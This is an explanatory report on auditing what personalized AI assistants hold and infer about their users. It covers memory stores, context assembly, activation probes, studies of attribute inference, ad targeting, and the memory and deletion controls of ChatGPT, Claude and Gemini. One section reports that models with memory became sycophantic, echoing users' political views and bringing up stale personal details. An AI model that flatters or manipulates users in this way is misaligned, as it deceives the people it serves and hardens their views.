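# Auditing what a personalized AI assistant has inferred about its user

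## What does an assistant hold about its user, and in what forms?

A personalized AI assistant is a chatbot or software agent that adapts its answers to the individual who uses it. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on a large language model, a neural network that reads text and produces more text in reply. On its own, the network has only the text it is given and what it learned in training, so it carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. Providers have therefore added memory features. OpenAI launched its first in April 2024, a list of notes that ChatGPT wrote mostly when a user told it to remember something. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, its present system builds up memory in the background from many past chats.

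A user model, as distinct from the language model, is everything an assistant holds or infers about a particular user that can shape its answers. Researchers often use the term more narrowly. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, reserve it for the information a system uses in a decision. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, use it for a chat model's internal representation of the user, and give early evidence that an open-source model has one. The broad sense is more useful for auditing what a user model contains, because an auditor who looks in only one place will miss information held elsewhere.

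### Stated facts and inferences

Much of what an assistant holds about its users did not come from them directly. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to help her write a short email to her manager requesting sick leave. She does not mention her job role, her health or how she gets on with her manager, but a language model can plausibly work out something about all three because it was trained on a great deal of text about workplaces and how people write to their bosses. Alice's wish for sick leave is a stated fact, while the rest are inferences, meaning conclusions about the user that the user did not state.

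Monteiro and colleagues describe this as two hops. The first extracts facts from the user's messages, and the second uses general knowledge to derive further claims from those facts. They built software that performs both hops on a person's exported ChatGPT history, and they illustrate it with a fuller version of the sick-leave case. The user asks for edits to a sick-leave note, mentions waking up with a fever again, and offers to send a client handoff that night. The software infers, with 78 per cent confidence, that the user may feel work pressure while sick. It also infers that there may be an ongoing health problem. In this version the user states the fever, but the ongoing problem is still an inference.

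The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explicit preferences, which users specify themselves, from implicit ones, which a system must infer from behaviour or context. Explicit preferences are informative but sparse. Few people list their tastes and circumstances for a chatbot, so designers rely on implicit preferences.

A stored sentence such as "User has a chronic illness" looks the same whether Alice said so or a language model inferred it from two emails, unless the system also keeps a link to the messages behind the sentence. The software of Monteiro and colleagues keeps such links.

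### From past chats to a new answer

Suppose that, a month after the sick-leave email, Alice asks the same assistant to help plan a weekend away. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides a memory system's work into formation, evolution and retrieval. These operations account for most of what happens between the two requests.

Formation happens during or after the first chat. The system picks out what may be useful later instead of saving the whole conversation. From Alice's chat, it might write that she works with clients and reports to someone called Dana. It saves these notes in the memory store, the text about a user that the system keeps between conversations.

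Evolution means maintaining that store. New entries can repeat or contradict old ones, so the system has to merge, revise or discard entries. Xu and colleagues describe a system called Mem0, which handles each candidate memory with one of four operations: add, update, delete or do nothing. If Alice later mentions a new manager, the system should change the entry about Dana.

Retrieval begins when the request for a weekend away arrives. The system looks for relevant stored entries, often by converting the request and the entries into lists of numbers that are close together when the texts are similar in meaning, then selecting the entries closest to the request. It gives these to the language model as snippets of text or as a summary. Some systems retrieve once, at the start of a task, and others do so repeatedly. According to Anthropic's help page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build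 on previous context*, Claude carries saved topics into new conversations and can also search the text of past chats for particular details.

Xu and colleagues warn that memory stores may accumulate hallucinations (statements that a language model made up), particularly where the system relies on a language model to summarize. An invented detail about Alice can then turn up in unrelated conversations.

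Finally, the language model reads the assembled text together with Alice's new message and writes its answer. It makes more inferences at this point, even without a memory feature. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. A user mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar, and the model gives the rate against the euro. Asked for "the capital", it answers Paris. If the user had mentioned the Shibuya Crossing in Tokyo instead, the model would have given answers for Japan. The model has treated the user as French, although "the user is French" appears in neither the conversation nor the memory store.

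From here on, "belief" means a conclusion of this kind. The language model has a belief about the user when its answers or internal activity show that it treats something as true of the user, whether or not it is correct. The word implies nothing about whether the model is conscious.

### Stored text, assembled context and activations

Alice's user model can therefore sit in three different places, and an auditor needs different access to each.

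The memory store is the easiest to inspect because it consists of sentences that a person can read and, in many products, edit. Text is a common choice for personalized agents, but information about a user can also take forms that the user could not read on a settings page. Li and colleagues describe methods that compress a user's history into learned lists of numbers. One method reduces 50 such lists, each representing an event in that history, to 16. Xu and colleagues add that developers can also embed information about a user in the language model's parameters, where updating it is hard and often requires retraining.

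Even a readable store may leave out what matters most to the user. Anthropic states that, by default, Claude does not save topics related to health or several other sensitive subjects, such as religious beliefs and politics. After Alice's sick-leave email, her memory page might therefore contain nothing about illness, even though the language model read the email and could have inferred a good deal about her health while drafting a reply.

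The second place is the context that the system assembles for one request. In Li and colleagues' notation, *q* is the request, *x* is the kind of task and *S*<sub>u</sub> is everything that the system retains about user *u*. The system uses *S*<sub>u</sub> to build a smaller, request-specific state *C*(*u*, *x*, *q*), and the answer *o* is drawn from the distribution *p*(*o* | *q*, *C*(*u*, *x*, *q*)). In this formula, retained information affects the answer only through *C*. If an entry about Alice's manager is left out of *C* when she asks about a weekend away, it has no effect on the hotels she sees. *C* is not always an extract from the store, because the system may transform or combine entries. Someone who has read the whole store therefore still does not know what the language model received for a given request.

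The third place is inside the network. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes how a model takes in words, processes them as long lists of numbers called activations, and produces words again. The model computes these activations as it processes and generates text, and anything it has inferred about the user but not put into words must be somewhere among them.

Imagine a network whose lists contain only three numbers. After Alice's sick-leave request the list is (0.9, −0.4, 1.2), and after a colleague's request for ordinary holiday it is (0.1, −0.5, 0.2). No single position in the list stands for illness, but if we multiply the numbers by the weights 1, 0.5 and 1 and add the results, Alice's request scores 1.9 and her colleague's scores 0.05. If the same weights kept separating requests from sick and healthy people over thousands of conversations, we would have good reason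 to say that the activations carry information about illness. A probe is a small classifier that learns such weights from examples, and a decoder is a language model trained to answer questions in plain words about another model's activations.

Real lists are much longer. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied three small open models in which each list has 4,096 numbers. A model computes one such list for every token (a word or part of a word) at every layer of the network. When they compressed a list to 128 numbers, a probe could still recover nearly all the information about the user that it could from the full list. So the traces of a user in activations can be fairly compact, but they are not labelled, and nobody can look up "health" in them like a field in a database.

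Beliefs in activations also come in degrees. Holmov and colleagues represent each belief as a set of probabilities. For income, a model might assign 0.2 to "low", 0.7 to "middle" and 0.1 to "high". An audit that reports only "middle income" omits the model's uncertainty, which a user might well want to know when deciding whether to object.

### Coverage, faithfulness, accuracy and influence

Four standards apply to any method of auditing a user model. Two concern the audit's report, and two concern the item or belief the report describes.

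Coverage is how much of the user model the method reveals. A page listing every entry in Alice's memory store covers all of the store and none of her model's activations. Coverage is hard to express as a percentage because that would require a complete inventory of the user model, and no such inventory exists for activations.

Faithfulness is whether the audit's report matches what the system holds or believes, and accuracy is whether what the system holds or believes is true of the user. A report can be faithful even when the belief it reports is false. In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, one participant had pasted in the description of a job they were applying for, and the software took a detail in it to be true of the participant. Suppose an assistant did the same with an advertisement asking for ten years of nursing experience. It stores "User has ten years of nursing experience",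 and the memory page displays exactly that sentence. The stored entry is false, and the user can correct it only because the page reports it faithfully.

Choi and colleagues trained a decoder on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and tested it on real conversations whose participants had given their gender in a survey. The decoder's answer matched the participant's actual gender 61 per cent of the time and the model's belief, as revealed by its later responses, 73 per cent of the time. If both figures cover the same conversations, then in at least 12 of every 100 the decoder correctly identified the model's belief but that belief was wrong. Scoring the decoder against the survey alone would count those cases as failures of the audit.

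The opposite mistake is to take a user's agreement as evidence of faithfulness. In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, eighteen regular ChatGPT users rated 215 inferences that the researchers' software had drawn from their own histories, and they judged 77.2 per cent of the inferences accurate. That is a respectable score for the software, but Monteiro and colleagues caution that their study cannot determine whether ChatGPT had formed the same inferences.

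A stored item or belief has influence if it changes what the assistant does. Li and colleagues point out that a system may never retrieve a stored preference, and that a record it does retrieve may not alter the response. Similarly, a pattern of activations may accompany a certain kind of answer without causing it. To establish influence, an auditor has to change the item or belief, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the answers differ. For example, when Holmov and colleagues change the model's belief about the user's income from middle to low, its travel advice shifts towards cheaper options.

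### Why a belief is hard to check

Someone with access to the provider's database can, in principle, check whether the memory page faithfully reflects the stored text by comparing the two. Beliefs in activations can't be checked this way. Holmov and colleagues write that a model's belief about its user "has no external ground truth". Alice knows whether she is ill, but she cannot see what the model concluded about it. A researcher with a copy of the model can record every activation and still not know what the numbers mean. Anthropic has a method for translating activations into text, but acknowledges that nobody can directly check the translations because nobody knows what an activation really encodes.

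Researchers have therefore had to derive a reference standard from the model's own answers. Holmov and colleagues ask the model multiple-choice questions about the user. They average the probabilities over different orderings of the options, because the order can affect a model's answers. Choi and colleagues ask indirectly. They add an everyday question to the conversation, such as where to renew a driver's licence, and check what the reply assumes about the user. A reply that names an office in Tokyo, for example, reveals a belief about where the user lives. Choi and colleagues pool the results over several replies and call this the model's revealed belief.

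The questions can distort what they are meant to measure. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama models to write a third-person story about the user, the main character was almost always female, regardless of the preceding conversation. For the real conversations, they found only two prompts that worked well: a request for a Wikipedia-style biography box and a request for an obituary. Both worked only for gender, and only in the smaller of the two models. The 73 per cent figure above comes from these two prompts.

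Choi and colleagues also raise a more basic doubt about whether a model's "true" internal representation of an attribute is well defined. They mostly set the question aside and settle for a behavioural test. If a description of the model's beliefs predicts how the model will answer, including after researchers have altered its activations, they regard the description as good enough for most purposes.

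## How much can a model infer from ordinary text, and what harm can that do?

Attribute inference means inferring personal characteristics, such as someone's age, job or health. Since 2023, researchers have measured how well language models do this from Reddit comments, dating profiles, exported ChatGPT histories and the advertisements on a person's screen. The results suggest how much a user model could contain beyond what the user typed. In most of these experiments, however, researchers ask the model directly for its best guess, so the results show what a model can infer, which may differ from what a given product has inferred.

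### How weak cues combine

Spelling and slang suggest where a writer grew up, topics suggest their age or profession, and a passing reference can reveal their city. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains online about an intersection where they always get stuck waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where hook turns are common.

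Language models pick up such associations in training, as they learn to predict the next piece of a text, usually without any information about its author. *Language Models Model Us*, an essay from a 2023–24 research programme, points out that predicting well requires some understanding of who is writing.

Few cues are as informative as the hook turn. More often, several weak cues combine, and Bayes' rule describes how. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 of an assistant's 10,000 users have a baby at home. One user mentions being awake at four most mornings. If 30 per cent of the parents and 5 per cent of the other users mention this, the user is one of 300 parents and 450 others, so the chance of a baby is 40 per cent. The same user also asks for dinners to cook with one hand. If 16 per cent of the parents and 2 per cent of the others ask for that, this request alone gives 160 parents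 and 180 others, or a 47 per cent chance. Neither cue alone makes it more likely than not that the user has a baby.

To combine them, we start from the odds in the population and multiply by the strength of each cue, which is how much more common it is among parents than among others:

(1,000 / 9,000) × (0.30 / 0.05) × (0.16 / 0.02) = 1/9 × 6 × 8 ≈ 5.3

Odds of 5.3 to 1 amount to a probability of 84 per cent, and the user has never mentioned a child.

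The multiplication is valid only if the cues are independent within each group. A broken wrist can violate that assumption, because it can both disrupt sleep and put one hand out of action. If 10 per cent of the sleepless non-parents want one-handed recipes, instead of 2 per cent, the second ratio falls from 8 to 1.6 and the probability falls to 52 per cent. The result also depends on the starting population. If only 1 per cent of users have babies, the original two cues give a probability of 33 per cent. A language model need not do this calculation explicitly, but its guesses can go wrong in the same ways, by counting overlapping cues twice or by starting from the wrong population.

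### From Reddit comments to ChatGPT histories

Staab and colleagues collected 520 public Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments and spent about 112 hours labelling them by hand for eight attributes, including location, income and relationship status. They then gave the comments to nine language models and asked for three guesses per attribute. GPT-4 did best, matching the human label with its first guess 85.5 per cent of the time and with one of its three guesses 95.2 per cent of the time. It was most accurate on sex, at 98 per cent, and least accurate on income, at 63 per cent, though the income figure is based on only 40 labels. Staab and colleagues estimated that using the models costs a hundredth as much as using human labellers. They also ran the comments through a commercial anonymizer that removes the place names it detects. GPT-4 still guessed about 55 per cent of the locations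 correctly, down from 86 per cent.

These labels record what human readers concluded, which is not always true of the writer. The main test also included only attributes that a reader had inferred with reasonable certainty. The 85.5 per cent is therefore how often GPT-4 agreed with careful readers about attributes that had left traces in the text, not the share of all facts about a Reddit user that it could recover.

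*Language Models Model Us* avoids this problem by using what people had reported about themselves. Its data came from 2012 profiles on the dating site OkCupid, where users wrote short essays and listed their demographic details. The researchers discarded profiles containing words that revealed the user's gender, then showed GPT-3.5 about 300 words from each remaining user. The model got gender right 86 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for a baseline that used only the population shares. The figures were 82 and 60 per cent for ethnicity, and 79 and 56 per cent for college education.

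On sexual orientation, by contrast, GPT-3.5 did worse than the baseline, with 67 per cent accuracy against 93. Nearly everyone in the sample was straight, so weak cues should have changed its guesses very little, but GPT-3.5 gave them too much weight. On age it was more accurate than the baseline (66 per cent against 53), but its stated probabilities were so badly calibrated that it did no better than the baseline on the study's main measure.

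Messages to an assistant are quite different from Reddit comments and dating essays. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, studied the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who had also filled in a demographic survey. They had the open model Llama-3.3-70B flag every message in which users explicitly described themselves ("Being a 22-year-old student", for example), removed those messages, and asked the same model to infer age, gender and country from the rest. They scored the guesses with weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the labels a model applies are correct and when it finds more of the people each label fits. The scores were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket, compared with 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 for always guessing the most common answer.

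When Llama settled on the right gender or country, it usually did so within the first 5 per cent of a user's messages, but age took much longer. Zaman and Garimella also had Google and YouTube histories for 212 of the Indian participants. Chats led to better guesses about age, education and voting preference, while search queries led to better guesses about religion, gender and income.

Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) tested the more recent GPT-5.4 in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*. They drew 240 profiles from a national US health survey and had a language model play each person in a conversation with a supportive chatbot, with instructions to treat personal details as private. GPT-5.4 then tried to infer 21 attributes from each transcript. It guessed nine per conversation on average, and its first guesses were right 76.5 per cent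 of the time, so it correctly inferred about a third of each profile from a single conversation. Longer conversations revealed only slightly more than short ones.

Because the conversations were synthetic, Wang, Keedy and colleagues compared them with real counselling transcripts. The two sets contained almost the same amount of personal information, but in different proportions. GPT-5.4 found evidence of how depressed the person was in 86 per cent of the synthetic chats and 27 per cent of the real ones. It found evidence of the person's sex in 25 per cent of the synthetic chats and 86 per cent of the real ones. So the experiment probably overstates how much people's conversations reveal about their mental health and understates how much they reveal about their demographic background. It also counts both facts that the simulated users stated and facts that GPT-5.4 had to infer.

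Personality is harder to infer. *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey, 2026) describes small text classifiers trained on 62,090 real ChatGPT conversations from 668 people to sort each person into one of three levels on each trait. The classifiers beat chance in several cases but not all. For extraversion, their accuracy was 44 per cent above the baseline when people were discussing relationships or reflecting on themselves. *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that accuracy peaked at 61 per cent and rose with the length of the history. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) tested three general-purpose models, without training them for the task, on 555 interviews about recent emotional and social experiences,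 and concluded that their ability to infer personality was still limited. An auditor should expect a model's conclusions about someone's country to be more reliable than those about their conscientiousness.

### Inference from advertisements

A model can also learn about people from material they did not write. *When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2025) used 435,314 advertisements that Facebook had shown to 891 Australian volunteers between 2021 and 2023. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote a short description of each advertisement. It then used the descriptions to note what each browsing session suggested about the viewer, and combined those notes into a profile.

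The table gives the percentage of users it classified correctly, next to the result of guessing at random in proportion to Australian population statistics.

| Attribute | From advertisements | From population shares |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 74.9 | 49.9 |
| Age (seven brackets) | 41.2 | 14.9 |
| Education | 44.9 | 26.6 |
| Employment | 62.0 | 46.9 |
| Party preference | 39.9 | 19.9 |
| Income (twelve brackets) | 9.1 | 8.3 |

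The age guesses were better than they look, since they missed by less than one bracket on average. Calling everybody a full-time employee would have been right 56.7 per cent of the time, so the employment result is less impressive than it seems. The advertisements were almost no help in predicting exact income bracket.

Chen, Tag and colleagues also asked six people to judge 100 single sessions. On gender, GPT-5 scored 76 per cent, about the same as the people's 74 per cent. On employment, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 53 per cent, higher than the people's 38 per cent. The comparison is loose because the people looked at the pictures while the models read the prepared descriptions.

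The method works because Facebook's delivery system shows people advertisements they are likely to respond to, and these vary with who they are. The system still does this, although in 2022 Meta stopped advertisers from explicitly targeting categories such as religion and political belief. Chen, Tag and colleagues consider an attacker who collects the advertisements through an innocent-looking browser extension. An assistant that browses the web for its user would also see such advertisements, so its user model could in principle draw on them.

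### Can people tell what their text gives away?

People could avoid these inferences by rewording what they write if they could predict them. In *Beyond PII* (PII is personally identifiable information, such as names and phone numbers), Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested whether 240 adults in the United States could do both. Each participant read four short synthetic comments, each of which allowed a language model to infer exactly one of eight attributes. Participants rated how likely a model was to infer each attribute, then learned which one it could infer and tried to rewrite the comment to prevent the inference.

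Participants rated the right attribute "likely" or "very likely" 48 per cent of the time. Random answers would have scored 40 per cent, because two of the five points on the scale counted as a yes. Participants spotted location most often, at 67 per cent, and occupation least often, at 21 per cent. Only 8 per cent of them caught all four attributes, and people who used chatbots daily did no better than those who rarely used them. Participants also marked attributes that the comment did not reveal.

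Rewriting went worse, even though participants now knew what they had to hide. They blocked the inference in 28 per cent of cases, while ChatGPT, with the same information and a simple prompt, blocked it in 50 per cent. Rescriber is a tool that finds and removes personal details. In the comments where it found something to remove, it blocked the inference 24 per cent of the time when it replaced the details with placeholders and 12 per cent when it made them vaguer.

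One comment began "MBA felt right" and went on to say that doors had opened "career-wise & personally". One participant hid the writer's level of education by changing "MBA" to "Getting my degree". Another deleted "career-wise" but kept "MBA", which did not hide it. Wang, Taft and colleagues closely examined 124 rewrites and found paraphrasing in 60 per cent of them, but it worked only 37 per cent of the time. Replacing a specific term with a general one worked 67 per cent of the time, and adding ambiguity worked 71 per cent of the time. The researchers had deliberately picked a mix of successes and failures, so the ranking of the strategies is more informative than the percentages.

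People may be more careful with their own secrets than with a stranger's invented comment. But the participants knew the study was about privacy, and in the rewriting task they knew which attribute to protect. Ordinary users of an assistant have neither advantage, which is a good reason for an audit not to depend on them guessing what to look for.

### Sensitive conclusions and wrong ones

In the experiments, models could infer sensitive traits that users never disclosed. Llama inferred religion with an F1 of 0.71 and voting preference with 0.52 from the chats of the 212 Indian participants, after explicit self-descriptions were removed. An assistant's actions can also lead other people to such conclusions. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that books a hotel for a user with diabetes and asks for a refrigerator for medical supplies. The travel coordinator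 can guess the illness from that request.

Claims about further consequences rest mostly on argument. Staab and colleagues name targeted political campaigns, automated profiling and stalking as possible uses of inferred attributes, but did not observe any of them. Desmarais reports that the personality researchers consider the risk to an individual quite small and worry more about large-scale manipulation.

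Wrong inferences are just as well documented, and they affect some groups more than others. In Zaman and Garimella's experiment, Llama classified 165 of 360 women as men. It placed about a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis in the wrong country, often the United States or Britain, and it did not correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. Zaman and Garimella read 600 of Llama's explanations for its guesses and found four recurring stereotypes. Llama associated technical questions with men, technical skill with Westerners, fluent English with Americans and contemporary interests with youth. As in the baby example, it was reasoning from the wrong population. Removing everything users had said about themselves did not remove these assumptions.

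A conclusion can also become wrong over time. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined the entries ChatGPT had saved about its users and found temporary complaints recorded as ongoing conditions, such as a "persistent dry cough". Such an entry may remain after the cough has cleared up.

Zaman and Garimella warn that such errors could affect who sees offers of credit, jobs or housing, but no decision in their experiment depended on Llama's guesses. A model's stereotyped beliefs also don't necessarily influence its answers.

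### Reinforcing fears and opinions

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) quotes a memory entry stating that a user "has a fear of failure", particularly over major career decisions. If an assistant retrieves this entry whenever the user is considering a job offer, it might keep bringing up the fear and so help to sustain it. That is plausible, but the entry shows only that ChatGPT records such things, not what happens to the user as a result.

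There is more evidence about opinions. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports the effect in its title, and its measures included whether political explanations mirrored the user's perspective. Huang and colleagues cite two other sets of tests, PersistBench and OP-Bench, in which models with memory brought irrelevant old information into their answers and were sycophantic because of what they had remembered.

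All of this evidence is about the model's behavior. To document harm to users, researchers would have to follow them over time and show that what the assistant remembered had hardened their views or increased their fears.

### Advertising

ChatGPT shows ads to users on its Free and Go plans, and OpenAI says it uses their chats to select the ads. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, the company did this during its test by matching advertisers' submissions with the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats, among other things. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a page for advertisers, lists the intent of the current conversation as one signal and, if the user has personalization switched on, "select signals" from their wider use of ChatGPT. Users can turn personalization off, and OpenAI states that it then selects ads using only the current chat thread, not other threads or the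 user's advertising history.

Cornelißen (2026) reports in *ChatGPT-Werbung* that, under its privacy policy for the European Union, OpenAI now asks for users' consent before using their earlier chats for advertising. Without consent, OpenAI still uses the current chat, location, time of day and device type, relying on its "legitimate interest" as the legal basis.

OpenAI says that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers cannot access chats, chat history or memories. Advertisers receive only overall figures such as total views and clicks, according to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*. However, they can upload lists of email addresses or phone numbers for OpenAI to match with its users, according to tests by the news site 404 Media described in Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone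 Number and Android ID* (2026). OpenAI requires at least 25,000 matches before an advertiser can target the people on a list.

ChatGPT's advertising system matters to an audit because it makes its own inferences about the user. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes a purpose-built language model that interprets what a user wants over several turns of conversation. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Go Live With User Ad Controls*, ChatGPT's advertising settings have a separate tab for interests, which fills up as the user reacts to advertisements, and users can delete that data separately from everything else. Someone who checks only the memory summary therefore misses some of what ChatGPT lets them see.

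The possible harm is again mostly argued rather than demonstrated. Zaman and Garimella fear profiling without the user's awareness. The Facebook experiment suggests that if advertisements in ChatGPT reflect what people have told it, anyone who can see those advertisements might be able to infer things about the user. That would need testing, since a system that chose advertisements only by the current topic would reveal much less than one that drew on months of chats.

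### Inference as the source of usefulness

Inference also makes an assistant helpful. *Language Models Model Us* warns about deception and manipulation, but acknowledges that a model should explain gravity differently to an eight-year-old than to a physics postgraduate. In mental health, the most sensitive inference may also be the most valuable. Wang, Keedy and colleagues cite work in which models detected depression and suicidal thoughts from text, and a chatbot that missed them could do serious harm.

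Evidence as well as intuition supports the benefit. Monteiro and colleagues cite earlier findings that records of a user's past activity improve personalized answers across a range of tasks, and that inferences drawn from what people do on their computers help predict their next actions and goals. But records of past activity also contain many stated facts, so the first finding does not show how much of the improvement comes from inference.

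An assistant can also use an inference to help the user without sharing it with everyone involved. In the hotel example, Huang and colleagues note that the assistant could ask whether the room has a refrigerator without mentioning medication. This would get the user a refrigerator without revealing anything about diabetes to the coordinator.

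## What do memory pages show, and what do they leave out?

The easiest way to check what an assistant has concluded about you is to open the memory page in its settings. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each have one. Some pages list what the assistant has stored, while others only summarize it. None shows everything the assistant can use to personalize an answer.

### How ChatGPT's memory became a summary

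The April 2024 version of ChatGPT's memory kept notes that OpenAI calls saved memories. ChatGPT wrote them only during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". OpenAI now compares the experience to talking with someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. The notes also went out of date. But users could read every entry and delete the ones they didn't want.

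In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which goes through past chats and decides what to keep without being told to. Soon afterwards the programmer Simon Willison discovered its effects by accident. In *llm-memory*, Willison (2026) describes giving ChatGPT a photograph of a dog and asking it to dress the dog in a pelican costume. ChatGPT also added a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay", which he had not asked for. When he asked why, it replied that this was partly because he had mentioned being there before. Memory also spoiled an experiment on whether a model could work out where a photograph was taken, because earlier chats had already given ChatGPT the area.

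The current system dates from June 2026. OpenAI says that this version of dreaming is good enough to work without the saved list, and that the earlier version never was. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the result as a prose profile, divided into categories such as work, hobbies and travel, in place of bullet points. Users read about this profile on a page called the memory summary. OpenAI says they review the memories "through a summary of them", so the page is separate from the memories and, like any summary, can misrepresent them.

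### What OpenAI's tests measure

OpenAI wants memory to carry useful context into later chats, follow the user's preferences and constraints, and stay current as time passes. It tests each aim with requests that a system can answer well only if it remembers the right thing. For example, if a user asks what to buy for "my underwater photography setup", the answer should fit the camera they discussed in an earlier chat. If a vegetarian asks for meal ideas, the suggestions should be vegetarian. If someone who has returned from Singapore asks where to get a takeaway tonight, the system should not suggest places in Singapore.

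According to The Decoder, the success rate for recalling facts rose from 41.5 per cent with the 2024 system to 67.9 per cent in 2025 and 82.8 per cent in 2026. For preferences, it rose from 31.4 to 71.3 per cent over the same period. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* puts the 2025 figure for preferences at 55.3 per cent. The score for staying current rose from 52.2 per cent in 2025 to 75.1 per cent in 2026.

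These are large improvements in usefulness, but the tests don't measure transparency. A system with no memory page could score 100 per cent on all three. The scores also don't show whether a system failed because it never stored the detail about the camera, stored it but didn't retrieve it, or retrieved it but didn't use it.

Keeping memories current can introduce errors. In OpenAI's example, the system changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. If the user cancelled the trip without telling ChatGPT, the update replaces a fact they stated about their plans with a false inference about their past.

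### What the ChatGPT summary omits

OpenAI's help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, says that the memory summary does not contain everything ChatGPT remembers. The summary may omit details that are less relevant, "unsuitable for the summary", or from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually. OpenAI does not explain what makes a detail unsuitable. If sensitive details count as unsuitable, the summary could omit a conclusion about Alice's health for that reason, and she would have no way to tell whether ChatGPT had drawn one.

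The summary is only part of what ChatGPT can use. Depending on the user's plan and region, it can also draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files, and connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT has no separate storage limit on what it can reference from past chats. It may include remembered details in web searches, such as a user's diet when looking for restaurants, which affects the results. Even with memory switched off, OpenAI still allows what it calls limited safety and security uses of context in rare, high-risk situations.

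A feature called Sources, which may appear below an answer, can show some of the past chats, saved memories, files and emails that the system assembled as context for that answer. This is often more useful than a general profile. With Sources, Willison might have been able to trace the Half Moon Bay sign to a particular chat. However, OpenAI warns that the feature may not show every factor that shaped a response. A source may also be listed without having influenced the answer.

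By OpenAI's own account, the summary is incomplete. It is also unknown how accurately the summary reflects the underlying memories, because users cannot compare the two.

### Removing one fact from ChatGPT

Suppose Alice wants ChatGPT to forget that she was ill. According to OpenAI, she has to remove the information from the memory summary and her saved memories, and delete every chat that mentions it, including archived ones. She also has to delete any doctor's letter she uploaded. If her connected Gmail contains an email about a doctor's appointment, she has to delete the email or disconnect Gmail, but disconnecting it does not delete earlier chats that used the email.

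Deleting the sick-leave chat may leave behind a saved memory that ChatGPT made from it, and deleting that memory doesn't delete the chat. The "Don't mention this again" button only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up. It deletes neither the chat nor the memory, so after pressing it Alice would see less evidence of a fact that the system still stores.

The more drastic "Delete and turn off memory" control erases what the summary shows but also keeps the chats, so ChatGPT may build new memories from them if Alice turns memory back on. If she turns off the setting that lets ChatGPT refer to past chats, OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT learned from them for deletion within 30 days. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

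The summary is therefore a poor checklist for deletion. A fact missing from it may still be in an archived chat.

### Claude's topics and searches

Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction, from a summary to separate entries. Claude's older system, which a few organizations still use, wrote a summary of the user's chats and updated it every 24 hours. Claude now saves individual topics during the conversation. Anthropic states that everything Claude remembers appears under Topics in the settings, where the user can open, edit or delete each one. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* describes this as viewing memory "exactly how Claude sees it".

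That is a much stronger claim than OpenAI makes, and users can partly check it. Anthropic includes all memory data in its data exports, so a user can compare an export with the page. An entry that appeared only in the export would disprove the claim, while a perfect match would be weaker evidence for it, because Anthropic produces both the export and the page.

On paid plans, Claude can also search past chats, which can turn up far more than the topics it saved. These searches appear in the conversation as tool calls, which are visible records that the model has used a piece of software, and Claude adds citations that link to the original chats. In September 2025, when chat search was the only kind of memory available to individual subscribers, Willison praised the design for showing when and how Claude uses earlier conversations. Anthropic describes no tool call or citation for the saved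 topics that Claude now carries into new chats, so users may not be able to tell that a saved topic has shaped an answer.

Claude is more open about saving sensitive information. Saving topics such as health is off by default, and if the user turns it on, a notice appears each time Claude saves one. Claude never saves some information, including government ID numbers, criminal history and immigration status, even on request, and Anthropic says Claude will tell the user so.

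Deletion has become harder in one respect. Anthropic says the old system's synthesis dropped information from a deleted chat within 24 hours. The new topics remain after the user deletes the chat that produced them. Alice would have to delete the chat as well as the topic, because Claude could otherwise still find her illness by searching past chats. Anthropic also does not log individual members' edits to their memory, so an employer investigating a dispute could not use the company's audit log to see what an employee had changed.

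### Gemini's summary and labels

When Google first let Gemini recall past chats, in February 2025, Citron (2025), a Google product director, wrote that Gemini "may indicate" when it had done so. Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps* describes a "Previous chats" label below the answer, and Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes a "Your saved info" label for things the user asked Gemini to remember. Google warns that Gemini may display either label incorrectly, so a label could appear below an answer that did not use any past chat. OpenAI warns instead that the list in Sources may be incomplete.

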